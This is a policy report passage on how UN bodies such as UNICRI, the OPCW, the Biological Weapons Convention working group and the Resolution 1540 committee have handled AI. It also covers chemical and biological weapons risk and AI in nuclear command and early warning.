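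The Western Balkans training began with a request from Bosnia and Herzegovina's High Judicial and Prosecutorial Council. Investigators, prosecutors, judges and forensic experts from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and North Macedonia took part. Activities ran in Sarajevo, Skopje and Podgorica between November 2025 and March 2026, and included a tabletop exercise, a workshop on criminalisation, a course on building a case and a mock trial. The Brussels Times reported that the programme prepared 17 national trainers, including prosecutors, judges and police. The IAEA, the OPCW and several UN bodies were also involved.

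The value of these courses depends on whether the new trainers go on to teach. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors found that only a handful of the programme's training activities, including courses for trainers, had continued after their projects ended. The organisers in the Balkans taught their 17 trainers how to design courses so that the material could become part of national curricula, which would give the training a better chance of lasting.

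### No public sign of AI

The title of the 2015 side event included both national action plans and AI, but the main public accounts of the planning work do not mention AI. It is absent from both audits, UNICRI's announcement of Georgia's plan, the Commission's summary of the 2025 evaluation, the EU's current description of the programme and the Brussels Times account of the Balkan training. Governments treat much of this information as sensitive, so an individual country's plan may still refer to AI.

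In 2017 the Commission began to broaden the programme by using the network for other security matters, including cybercrime, explosives and maritime security. The auditors did not list AI among these. They warned that much of the basic CBRN work remained to be done, and several partner countries also worried about straying too far from it. UNICRI's training list has one course on chemical and biological crimes and separate courses on AI.

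The omission is unsurprising, because the programme's projects are supposed to start from needs that countries identify, and the questionnaire covers laws and institutions for CBRN materials. Only a government that already worried about AI would raise the subject.

The gap may not matter much for the misuse of AI. If a terrorist group uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent, the country will still need detectors, trained ambulance crews and prosecutors who understand the evidence, and an ordinary CBRN plan can cover all of these. Such a plan would do little if people lost control of an AI system, because guarding laboratories and borders would not contain the system.

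## How UNICRI's AI work moved towards crime and policing

UNICRI ran its work on AI separately from its CBRN planning, though at first it presented AI to the diplomats who came to its meetings on CBRN risks. Within a few years the AI programme was working mainly with police forces, and by late 2026 its published priorities included neither superintelligence nor CBRN weapons.

### A centre in The Hague

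UNICRI dates the start of the programme to early 2015. The HSD Foundation, the Dutch security network that had helped with the 2015 briefing in The Hague, dates it to 2014 in its announcement *UNICRI Establishes the first United Nations Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017).

The programme's early aims were broad, and none was specific to crime. Cindy Smith, then UNICRI's director, said in September 2016 that the planned centre would improve understanding of the "risk-benefit duality" of AI and robotics. She wanted policymakers and officials to know more about both sides, and to start discussing the risks and possible solutions. UNICRI planned a risk assessment, training, expert meetings and conferences, and hoped to help countries exchange technology for the UN's development goals. UNICRI listed six notable events from the programme's first two years, four of which took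 place at meetings on CBRN risks or chemical weapons. The other two were courses on AI for journalists, one of which also included security professionals.

Smith and the Dutch ambassador Johan van der Werff signed the host agreement in September 2017. The city of The Hague and the Dutch foreign ministry supported the new Centre for AI and Robotics, which UNICRI had described as the first of its kind in the UN system. HSD Foundation's announcement still listed health, education, energy and economic inclusion before crime among the areas that AI would benefit.

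The Centre took on this narrower focus early. *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an undated UNICRI web page from those years, described the Centre's perspective as one of "crime and security". It argued that nobody was holding a dedicated international discussion of AI from the perspective of police and national security bodies. It said that AI might help them follow changes in criminal networks, for example, and that robots could deal with bomb threats. The page also covered some wider dangers, including physical harm from the technologies and the possibility that mass unemployment would lead to uncontrolled migration and more crime. It did not mention CBRN weapons or superintelligence. In July 2018, within a year of the host agreement, the Centre and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, held a meeting in Singapore on AI in law enforcement.

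### Guidance for police and reports on misuse

The partnership with INTERPOL led to the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, a set of guides and questionnaires for police forces that use AI or want to. The European Union helped to fund the toolkit. It applies to every use of AI and every stage of a system's life, according to *The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)*, a profile by GFCE, a network for cyber security training. A police force could therefore consult it before buying a facial recognition system, while using the system, and when deciding whether to retire it.

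The toolkit is not legally binding, so it helps only where police chiefs choose to follow it, and the forces that most need it may be the least likely to do so. UNICRI has since published another report on how police can earn public trust by being open about their AI systems.

The Centre also studied how criminals might use AI. On 19 November 2020, UNICRI, the EU police agency Europol and the security company Trend Micro published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (UNICRI, 2020). It covered existing crimes and ones the three organisations expected. Digital Watch's *New report underlines malicious uses of artificial intelligence* gives examples: better ransomware, ways to evade image recognition and voice checks, and malware that searches a victim's files for valuable documents. The joint report put particular emphasis on deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images,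 audio or video. According to Riehle's (2021) summary, *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, its recommendations included using AI to fight crime and doing more research on defensive technology.

The report came out two years before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly a record of what specialists expected. Their prediction that AI would help criminals reach more victims in less time has held up well.

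*Algorithms and Terrorism*, by UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), dealt with similar questions about terrorists. According to Digital Watch, it was launched in June 2021 at an event connected with the UN's counter-terrorism week. The report considered cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, deepfake propaganda and the financing of terrorism, according to Koithara's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*. Antonia Marie De Meo, UNICRI's director at the time, gave self-driving car bombs as another example. In a passage quoted by Fox News, she said only that AI "could conceivably" be used to further terrorism.

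On CBRN the report has little. It briefly considers biological weapons that would target people with particular genes, and treats the idea as speculative.

Koithara dates the report to May 2025, but it is from 2021, and a reader could mistake the report's forecasts for a current assessment. In 2021 the public did not yet have chatbots that could answer detailed questions about chemistry and biology, so the report is poor evidence on today's worry that an AI model might help someone make a weapon.

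At the same event, UNICRI and UNCCT launched a companion report on using AI against terrorists' online activity in South and South-East Asia, so even the counter-terrorism project was partly about helping the authorities use AI themselves.

AI for Safer Children does the same for investigations of child sexual abuse. UNICRI works on it with the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, and offers investigators specialised training and an online platform, the Global Hub. UNICRI says that AI has already helped police find children who had been missing for a long time and disrupt trafficking rings, though it does not credit its own programme with those results. The institute has also published research on child exploitation material that offenders make with AI.

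The Centre also trains judges. Qatar's ambassador opened a programme for judges from the country's Supreme Judiciary Council on 27 October 2025, according to the Embassy of Qatar in The Hague's *Ambassador of the State of Qatar inaugurates the first Judicial Capacity-Building Program* (2025). UNICRI thinks AI can help courts find precedents and manage cases, but it warns about biased algorithms and systems that reach decisions in ways nobody can inspect.

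### The Centre's priorities in 2026

UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists the Centre's eight priority areas. Two concern misuse: the use of AI by criminals and terrorists, and deepfakes. The other six are about how the authorities can or should use AI in policing generally, facial recognition, criminal investigations, cyber security, counter-terrorism, and courts and prisons.

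The audience for UNICRI's AI work has changed along with its subject. The early programme was meant for policymakers and officials of UN member states, who could have proposed international rules on AI. The current one supports police, courts and prison services, which have to work within existing rules and have little use for briefings on how to control a superintelligent system.

UNICRI calls these eight items "some" of its priorities, so the list is incomplete. A study of how terrorists might use AI to make a nerve agent would fit under the item on criminals and terrorists, but none of the eight would cover superintelligence.

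### Why the focus changed

Irakli Beridze launched the programme and was still in charge of it in 2026, so a change of leadership at the Centre cannot explain the move towards crime and policing.

UNICRI's mandate explains why its AI work moved towards crime and policing better than it explains when. The same mandate was in force when UNICRI had Bostrom speak to diplomats, and UNICRI still counts "the risks and benefits of technological advances" among its areas of work. The mandate evidently allows a side event on superintelligence. A permanent centre on that subject is harder to justify, because its work has to satisfy a board that reports to the UN's crime commission year after year.

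The mandate doesn't explain well why UNICRI's AI work leaves out CBRN weapons, though. Terrorism falls well within the mandate, and UNICRI does a lot of CBRN work. The institute's internal organisation may matter more. It handles security governance, which includes CBRN, separately from new technologies, with different staff and donors.

The Centre's funding and partnerships also leaned towards policing. The EU supported the police toolkit, and the partner in AI for Safer Children is an interior ministry, which naturally wants help with investigations. Japan paid for the research on AI and counter-terrorism, according to UNCCT and UNICRI (2021). The Centre would have struggled to keep a researcher on the control problem without a donor who wanted that work.

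But these facts do not show who came up with the projects. UNICRI may have designed them first and then looked for money. The Dutch authorities also backed the Centre while its stated aims were still broad, which counts against the view that donors would pay only for work on crime.

Member states as a group do not seem to have asked UNICRI for anything else. ECOSOC's *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (2025), a draft resolution adopted on 10 June 2025 (UNICRI, 2025), refers to the opportunities and risks of rapid technological change and to the "potential for misuse". It asks UNICRI to keep using evidence and data in its work and links this to organised crime and terrorism. It does not name AI or mention CBRN risks or loss of control.

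By then the Centre had been working on policing for about seven years, so the resolution cannot have caused the change, but it suggests that governments were content with the result. ECOSOC also encouraged UNICRI to start preparing its programme for 2027 to 2030, and any government that wants the Centre to return to larger risks could ask for that during the preparations.

The growth of AI work elsewhere in the UN also came too late to explain why UNICRI first chose policing, but it may help to explain why UNICRI has stayed with it. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a survey by the UN's telecommunications agency, counted 729 projects across 53 UN entities, up from 406 a year earlier. UNIDIR has its own AI centre, and the General Assembly has set up the Scientific Panel. A small institute has good reason to keep to the subject it knows when so many other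 UN bodies work on AI.

The most likely explanation for this shift is UNICRI's mandate together with its need for funding. A permanent office, unlike a side event, needs a steady supply of projects. Policing gave the Centre projects that its board could approve and donors would fund, and nobody appears to have offered it similar projects on superintelligence.

### A sensible choice that left a gap

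The move towards crime and policing looks sensible given what UNICRI can do. Police forces were already adopting AI, and a false facial recognition match can get an innocent person jailed. UNICRI has worked with police and courts for decades, but it had no similar standing with the companies and laboratories that build advanced AI.

UNICRI's recent research on crime supports this case. On 30 September 2026 the institute presented a global study, *Crime and Justice in a Changing World*, at the UN crime congress in Abu Dhabi (allAfrica, 2026). The study found that homicide rates had fallen while organised crime was growing in many regions. It also found that generative AI and cybercrime services for hire allow people to commit serious crimes without a sophisticated organisation, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Homicides fall as organised crime grows more profitable*. The study cites a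 2025 survey of 42 countries in which 57 per cent of adults had experienced a scam and 23 per cent had lost money within a year, though not all of those scams involved AI.

The study also concluded that regulation is lagging behind governments' use of AI and surveillance tools. The police toolkit is meant to reduce this gap.

The strongest criticism of UNICRI is that it appears to have neglected the overlap between AI and CBRN risks. It helped to run a CBRN network of dozens of countries and had a centre that studied how terrorists might use AI. Few if any other UN bodies had both. Without a new mandate, its staff could have raised AI at the regional round tables, or updated the 2021 terrorism report once chatbots could give useful scientific advice. There is no public sign that they did either. UNICRI may have done some of this work in private, but officials in most countries could not have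 learned from it.

It is less clear how much the UN lost when UNICRI stopped talking about superintelligence. The institute had briefed diplomats on the subject almost eight years before the Security Council's first meeting on AI. If the briefings had continued, more delegations might have come to that meeting knowing something about the control problem. But briefings would not have given the UN a way to examine AI systems, and a small crime institute would have struggled to judge conflicting technical claims about when superintelligence might arrive. Other bodies could take up superintelligence at least as well as UNICRI could, but few were as well placed to work on AI and CBRN together.

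### What the UN80 reform means for UNICRI

The Secretary-General's UN80 reform may soon move UNICRI, including the Centre, into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). In September 2025 he argued that this would place UNICRI's expertise within a global network. In the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (May 2026), he said the purpose was to connect work on crime prevention and criminal justice more closely.

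In May 2026 this was still a plan. The Secretary-General saw good reason to expect the decision on the research and training institutes to reach the responsible UN bodies on schedule, but he admitted that progress on structural changes had been "arduous". He blamed vested interests, bureaucratic inertia and fear of disruption, among other things. ECOSOC adopted UNICRI's statute, so it would presumably have to agree before the institute lost its autonomy.

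The reform plans for the other institutes are different. The May report proposes moving UNRISD, a social development research institute, into the United Nations University. It leaves UNIDIR out of its list of research and training mergers, although the 2025 report had included UNIDIR.

The merger of the UN's two training institutes has gone furthest. The General Assembly endorsed it in September 2026, and the new body should start work on 1 January 2027. Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026) also reports expected savings of up to $7 million. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation complained during the debate that the plan was badly prepared, with no alternatives and no full assessment of its pros and cons. Governments could raise the same objections to a plan for UNICRI.

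UNSSC, one of the two training institutes, did not mention UNICRI when it announced the decision. UNICRI was still presenting research under its own name at the end of that month, and it has advertised a master's programme that runs until November 2027.

Moving UNICRI would not save the UN much money. The 2025 report lists six research and training institutes that together spend about $211 million a year, and UNICRI accounts for less than 6 per cent of that. It is funded by voluntary contributions, so cutting its budget would not directly reduce what member states have to pay.

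UNODC also has financial problems. According to GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, the office announced at the end of 2025 that it planned cuts of $130 million for 2026 and 2027, partly because the United States had reduced its funding. Tennant (2026) described the office as dealing with those cuts and the UN80 reform while preparing for a new executive director, Monica Juma.

Inside UNODC, the AI centre would probably focus even more on crime. The merger could still help narrow the gap between AI and CBRN work, because UNODC already helps states apply the treaties against nuclear terrorism and has a terrorism prevention branch. Staff doing this work could directly use research on how terrorists might combine AI with CBRN materials, if a donor would pay for it.

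## How the chemical and biological weapons bodies have taken up AI

While UNICRI's AI centre was concentrating on police work, the bodies that deal with chemical and biological weapons were asking whether AI could help people make such weapons. In these bodies, scientists usually assess a new technology first, then an official or committee takes their advice to governments, which decide whether to change anything. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons received its scientists' advice on AI in March 2026. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating how to get such advice, and the last scheduled session of their talks opens on 7 December.

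### How much AI helps would-be weapon makers

In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues took a company's software for finding new medicines and used it to look for poisons instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons.

The number is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many were as toxic as the software predicted. Even with a correct prediction, an attacker would still have most of the work to do. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had trained chemists, plenty of money and a weapon invented by others decades earlier, but its sarin was still impure. Urbina and his colleagues were also specialists using specialist software, so their experiment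 is poor evidence about what a beginner could do with a chatbot.

Two tests in 2025 suggested that chatbots could help a good deal. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) compared AI models with expert virologists on 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The experts could search the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities, but they averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. That spring Anthropic ran a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged about 25 per cent, while those who also had the company's Claude Opus 4 model, without its usual safeguards, averaged about 63 per cent. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter protections.

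A much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), tested what people could do in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. That is about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was wide, from a moderate disadvantage to more than double the chance of success.

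The dispute is mostly about what holds would-be attackers back. The 2025 tests are worrying if attackers mainly lack knowledge and a sound plan. If what they lack is mainly the skill that comes from years in a laboratory, the 2026 trial matters more, and it is fairly reassuring. But it tested complete beginners with models from mid-2025. Models have improved a lot since then, and someone with a biology degree might get more out of them than a beginner would. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not give novices a virologist's skills in 2025, but much weaker evidence about the risk today.

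All three studies were about biology, and their results may not carry over to chemistry, where there is less evidence of this kind. Officials can sound more certain than the research justifies. At a 2026 London conference on chemical weapons, the US defence official Cassandra Simmons-Brown said that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were rapidly making such weapons easier to get and use, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. She was presumably talking about existing AI rather than superintelligence in the usual sense. AI executives have given the Security Council similar warnings about biological weapons.

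### The OPCW's working group

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention heard about AI at UNICRI's briefing in The Hague in November 2015, but the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, was already following the subject. It had noted the growth of shared chemical databases in 2012. In 2018 it devoted a section of a report to big data and AI, according to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

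The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. In April the Director-General met ten outside experts. In July he told the Executive Council, the smaller body of states that oversees the organisation between annual conferences, that he would set up a temporary working group on AI. The advisory board had recommended one (OPCW, 2025). In October Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the convention, with 190 participants representing 46 of the convention's 193 parties.

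The working group ran from January to December 2025. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the advisory board chaired its 15 members, who came from 14 countries. Scientists from Australia, South Korea and South Africa and a colonel from Austria led its four subgroups, according to a presentation by OPCW (2026). The United States and the European Union paid for the work, and China hosted one of the three meetings, in Shanghai. The members agreed on their recommendations by consensus, which has some significance because the United States and China are rivals on this subject, although the members were experts and not negotiators.

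The group focused on developments that already mattered to the OPCW and set aside what it called speculative or long-term possibilities, which put superintelligence outside its scope.

The group's most important finding was that AI tools can now do part of the planning that used to depend on practical experience. Chemists learn many skills by doing, such as how to rescue a failing reaction or make more than a small sample. In the past, the need for this experience helped keep people from making chemical weapons, as did the difficulty of getting ingredients and equipment. The group concluded that AI tools lower the technical barriers and save time, but it did not try to measure by how much.

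It focused particularly on the combination of AI with automated laboratories. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. The US research organisation RAND has identified 15 such providers. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. These systems are still most common in advanced research, but commercial versions are spreading.

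Automated laboratories could weaken the reassurance from the 2026 trial. If a beginner's lack of manual skill is the main obstacle, a robot might remove it. Automated laboratories also make some existing controls less useful, because authorities often look for suspicious purchases of chemicals or equipment, and a customer of a cloud laboratory might buy neither. But the provider knows what its machines are doing and can check who its customers are, keep records and refuse an order, which nobody can do with a secret laboratory.

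The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans more than inspectors routinely check. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including those not yet invented, but routine checks rely heavily on lists of known chemicals. According to the working group, thousands of molecules that resemble known warfare agents may be just as lethal but fall outside the current controls. A new poison designed with AI for use as a weapon would already be illegal, but ordinary declarations and inspections might not detect it.

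### Sixteen recommendations, mostly for the staff

Half of the group's 16 recommendations are about improving the OPCW's own work. States send the organisation declarations in several languages, and AI could translate them, extract the data and look for inconsistencies, with a human expert checking the results. The group also wanted AI models that help identify chemicals, simulated facilities for training inspectors and a secure chatbot cut off from the internet. It advised the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, because it would struggle to judge these tools without them.

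To address misuse, the group also recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and warn them about the risks. It said the OPCW should identify signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual patterns of questions to these tools. The group suggested workshops with experts from member countries to draw up the list.

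One of the group's proposals was that the OPCW explore using AI to look for unknown chemicals of concern, and for ways of making known weapons from ingredients that are not on the lists. The findings could show governments where their controls are out of date. They would also be useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would have to guard them carefully.

The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. OPCW staff can ask a software company to check its customers but cannot require it to. National governments can pass laws requiring such checks, because the convention already obliges them to forbid people on their territory from making chemical weapons. But the group named member states as actors in only one of its 16 recommendations, which was that they pair countries that are advanced in AI with countries that are just starting, with the OPCW's help. It did not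 recommend that they change the convention or adopt a rule for AI developers.

### What governments did with the advice

Governments receive the advisory board's findings with a written reply from the Director-General. In the 2025 reply, the Director-General wrote that AI and related technologies were fundamentally reshaping fields such as synthetic biology and organic chemistry (OPCW, 2025). Governments can use the reply as a basis for discussion, but they do not have to act on it.

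OPCW member states met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026 for their first annual conference since the AI report. It was also the first for the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland. According to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, the programme included the 2027 budget, elections to the Executive Council and a review of how countries had implemented the convention. AI came up in the speeches. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain said that AI could help both peaceful chemists and inspectors, but might also change the kind of threat governments face and how common it is. By early December, there was no public sign that the conference had decided on the working group's report.

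This does not necessarily mean that governments rejected it. The OPCW's staff can carry out most of the recommendations without a new decision if they have the money, so the 2027 budget may matter more than any resolution on AI would have.

OPCW members also had to discuss actual chemical attacks, which were more urgent than a possible future threat from AI. The British statement said much more about Russia's use of chemicals against Ukrainian troops, and about allegations from Sudan, than about AI.

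A larger change could come at the convention's next review conference, in 2028. Britain had already told the Executive Council that governments should use the conference to update the verification system in light of new technology, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. But the working group's evidence will be more than two years old by then, which is one reason the group wanted the OPCW to keep monitoring AI.

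### The biological convention still has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has only a small support unit, which helps with meetings and paperwork. Inspectors would also find it harder to check for biological weapons than for chemical ones. A laboratory studying a disease may have the same germs and equipment as one preparing a weapon, and a small sample can grow into a large stock, so counting stored samples would prove little.

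In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks depended on consensus, so they came to a halt.

Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said this ended a 21-year deadlock. His remarks appear in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie.

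The group can recommend legally binding measures, and verification is one of its seven topics. The review conference also asked it to design a permanent way of reviewing new science. Every party can take part, and the group decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

The 2022 conference wanted the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the December 2025 session closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). Another session in February 2026 made only modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

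### A science review, but nothing specific on AI

The science review is the part of the plan that matters most for AI. A review group would report to the parties every year, and the review conference, held every five years, would receive a compilation of these reports. Working groups could each study one subject for a fixed time, much as the OPCW's group studied AI. The scientists would take part as individuals rather than as government representatives, and would have to declare conflicts of interest.

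A trial in February 2024 showed how a scientific advisory body for the convention could work. IAP, an international network of science academies, brought 38 technical experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as one, with AI as the test subject. The experts said that AI's effects on biology would need continuous review rather than a single report. The OPCW's group reached the same conclusion two years later.

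The working group has been less specific. The October 2025 version of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) refers to "emerging and converging technologies" in its measures on science, but those measures do not name AI. It encourages governments to share what they know, promote voluntary codes of conduct and watch for technologies that people might misuse. Under the draft, governments "should" consider their own circumstances when they develop measures against misuse. CBW Events reported no AI-specific agreement from the August 2026 session.

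The general wording may not be a weakness, because a text that names today's technology can look dated by the next review conference, and AI clearly falls under emerging technologies. But the draft measures on science require almost nothing. A government could carry them out by presenting a paper on AI at a meeting once every few years.

The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, was more direct about AI than the draft. When he opened the August session, he mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to understand and control them, but he also saw opportunities for medicine in the same work.

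At the General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention. American officials discussed the idea at a side event in Geneva that December, but many aspects remained unresolved, according to CBW Events. AI might well find suspicious patterns in published research, trade records or satellite images. But it would also need information from inside laboratories, and the convention gives nobody the right to enter them and collect it. AI could therefore help inspectors but seems unlikely to replace an agreement to allow inspections. At the August session, the United States also raised questions about describing verification arrangements as legally binding.

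### The August session and the last week of talks

At the start of the August session, the chair, Meyer, asked delegates to formally confirm a good deal of text they had approved in informal meetings. They objected to the first paragraph he put to them, and then to others. Meyer adjourned early and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

The talks then improved, and by the end of the week delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally. The rest included much of what they had disagreed about for years. They had not settled whether the new bodies would need consensus for their own decisions, or what the annual meeting of the parties would do. They were still divided over trade sanctions and over whether verification arrangements could be legally binding. Only the United States still opposed compromise wording on regional and gender balance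 in the choice of scientists. Everything agreed so far is provisional, and no government has to stand by it if the whole report fails.

Iran and Russia had objected in the preceding sessions, while most delegations broadly supported the draft's direction. Some delegates were privately wondering whether to move the work to another treaty, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

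The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Bencini was optimistic about the session in August but warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Even an agreement would not bring inspectors, because the draft would send verification to another working group. The new science review would also need approval from the 2027 review conference. Meyer wanted that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because the next one is not until 2032.

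### Resolution 1540 and its committee

Unlike the two conventions, resolution 1540 binds every member of the UN. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed as running a black market in nuclear technology.

Under Resolution 1540, states must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also pass and enforce laws against it, guard dangerous materials and control exports. Speaking for Britain in March 2026, MacNaughtan called the resolution the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind (*Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*).

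A committee of the Council's 15 members follows what countries do about it, collects reports, organises training and helps governments write voluntary action plans. By March 2026, 185 states had sent at least a first report and 157 had named a contact person, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a preview of the Council's annual meeting on the subject. Most governments therefore take part, but these numbers don't measure whether their controls work, since a country can report a good law that its customs officers never apply.

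The committee has trouble running itself. In March it had six of its nine experts, and the Council's members had not yet agreed on who would chair it that year. The committee must approve any proposal from the experts, and one objection can block it. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to keep them under strict control. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

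Some states have raised AI when speaking about the resolution. At a 2025 meeting, Algeria's delegate told the Council that rapid technological progress, including AI, had intensified the threat from non-state actors, the United Nations reported. The UAE Mission to the UN has also warned the Council that such groups could misuse AI to acquire or develop weapons of mass destruction. The committee itself shows little sign of having taken up the subject. What's In Blue's account of the committee's 2025 activities and 2026 plans covers training, national reports and the dispute over the experts, but not AI.

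The committee might not need a new resolution to address AI. Resolution 1540's definition of "related materials" includes technology that could help someone design or make these weapons, if a treaty or national control list covers it. A government could therefore add certain AI models or chemical design tools to its own list and treat them as subject to its existing duty to control exports. That duty would be harder to apply to models that anyone can already download. The Council has to complete a full review of the resolution by December 2027. A member could propose guidance on AI then, but the others would have to agree.

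### Strong rules on weapons, weak ones on AI

All of the chemical and biological weapons bodies' work on AI so far is near the bottom of the order of outputs, unlike the rules on the weapons themselves, which are near the top.

| Body or rule | Force of the rule on weapons | Output on AI by early December 2026 | Next chance for a larger decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Binding, with inspections | A report with 16 recommendations | Review conference in 2028 |
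| Biological Weapons Convention | Binding, without inspections | Speeches and side events; a draft science review that could cover AI | Talks on 7–11 December 2026, then the 2027 review conference |
| Resolution 1540 | Binding on all UN members; states report on what they do | Speeches in the Security Council | Full review due by December 2027 |

The OPCW has made the most progress on AI, mainly because it had a standing board of scientists, staff who could support a year of meetings, and a Director-General who could start the work without a vote. Its inspection powers mattered less. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable board, staff or Director-General, and its parties have spent almost four years negotiating a substitute for the board. The Security Council can bind more states than either convention can, but its committee on resolution 1540 has only a few experts, and a single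 member can stop them from travelling.

The existing rules apply when AI is involved. Someone who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who learned from a textbook, and states have the same duty to prevent it. None of the three bodies has placed a duty on the companies that build the AI. National law and the companies themselves determine whether a model refuses to help or a cloud laboratory checks its customers.

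## Nuclear command, autonomous weapons and the disarmament institute

The main worry with chemical and biological weapons is that AI will help new people make them. A nuclear bomb, however, also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which no AI model can supply. Diplomats therefore worry more about what happens if the nine countries that already have nuclear weapons put AI into their nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and pass on orders.

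### How AI could raise nuclear risk

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that time. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, decide whether it is real and reach the president, who might have only a few minutes left to respond. AI could speed up the early steps, but the effect on risk depends on whether leaders get the time it saves. Leaders with a few extra minutes to think are less likely to make a terrible mistake. But if each side expects the other to act faster, both may plan to respond faster, and leaders could end up with less time than before.

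False alarms of nuclear attack are an older problem. In 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

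Officers would still need such doubts if AI made the warnings more accurate. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a warning system gives a convincing false alarm once every ten years. There would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If AI cut false alarms by 90 per cent, about 99 in every 100 alarms would still be false. These numbers are illustrative, but real attacks are so rare that most plausible numbers give a similar result. Yet officers who had seen the system perform well for years might stop questioning it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

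Advice that officers cannot trace to its sources adds to the problem. Petrov could compare a simple warning with what he knew about nuclear strategy, but an officer whose system combines thousands of signals into one assessment may be unable to see which of them set off the alarm. A language model that summarises intelligence can also write a convincing account of something that did not happen, and an enemy might tamper with its data.

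The UN General Assembly listed most of these dangers in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The argument is based on how the technology works and on false alarms from older computers, so it does not show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. AI might also catch mistakes that tired officers would miss.

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This solves only part of the problem, because a president who launched because of a false warning from an AI system would still meet that standard. France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy that commits them to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision, which seems to include early warning.

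Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, warned in October 2026 that the room for human judgment was shrinking, including in the nuclear domain. AI is gradually entering early warning and reconnaissance, and he found it "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

### AI that helps nuclear inspectors

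AI can also help to enforce nuclear agreements, where its mistakes are much less dangerous. The IAEA uses machine learning to scan surveillance video from nuclear sites and flag events such as someone unexpectedly removing a cask of radioactive material. A person then reviews the recording. The agency has trained its own models to search news, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of secret nuclear work. According to Defense News, IAEA official Tracy Brown told a UN meeting in October 2024 that the amount of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards had grown by 25 per cent in a decade, so the agency had to use its inspectors' time more efficiently.

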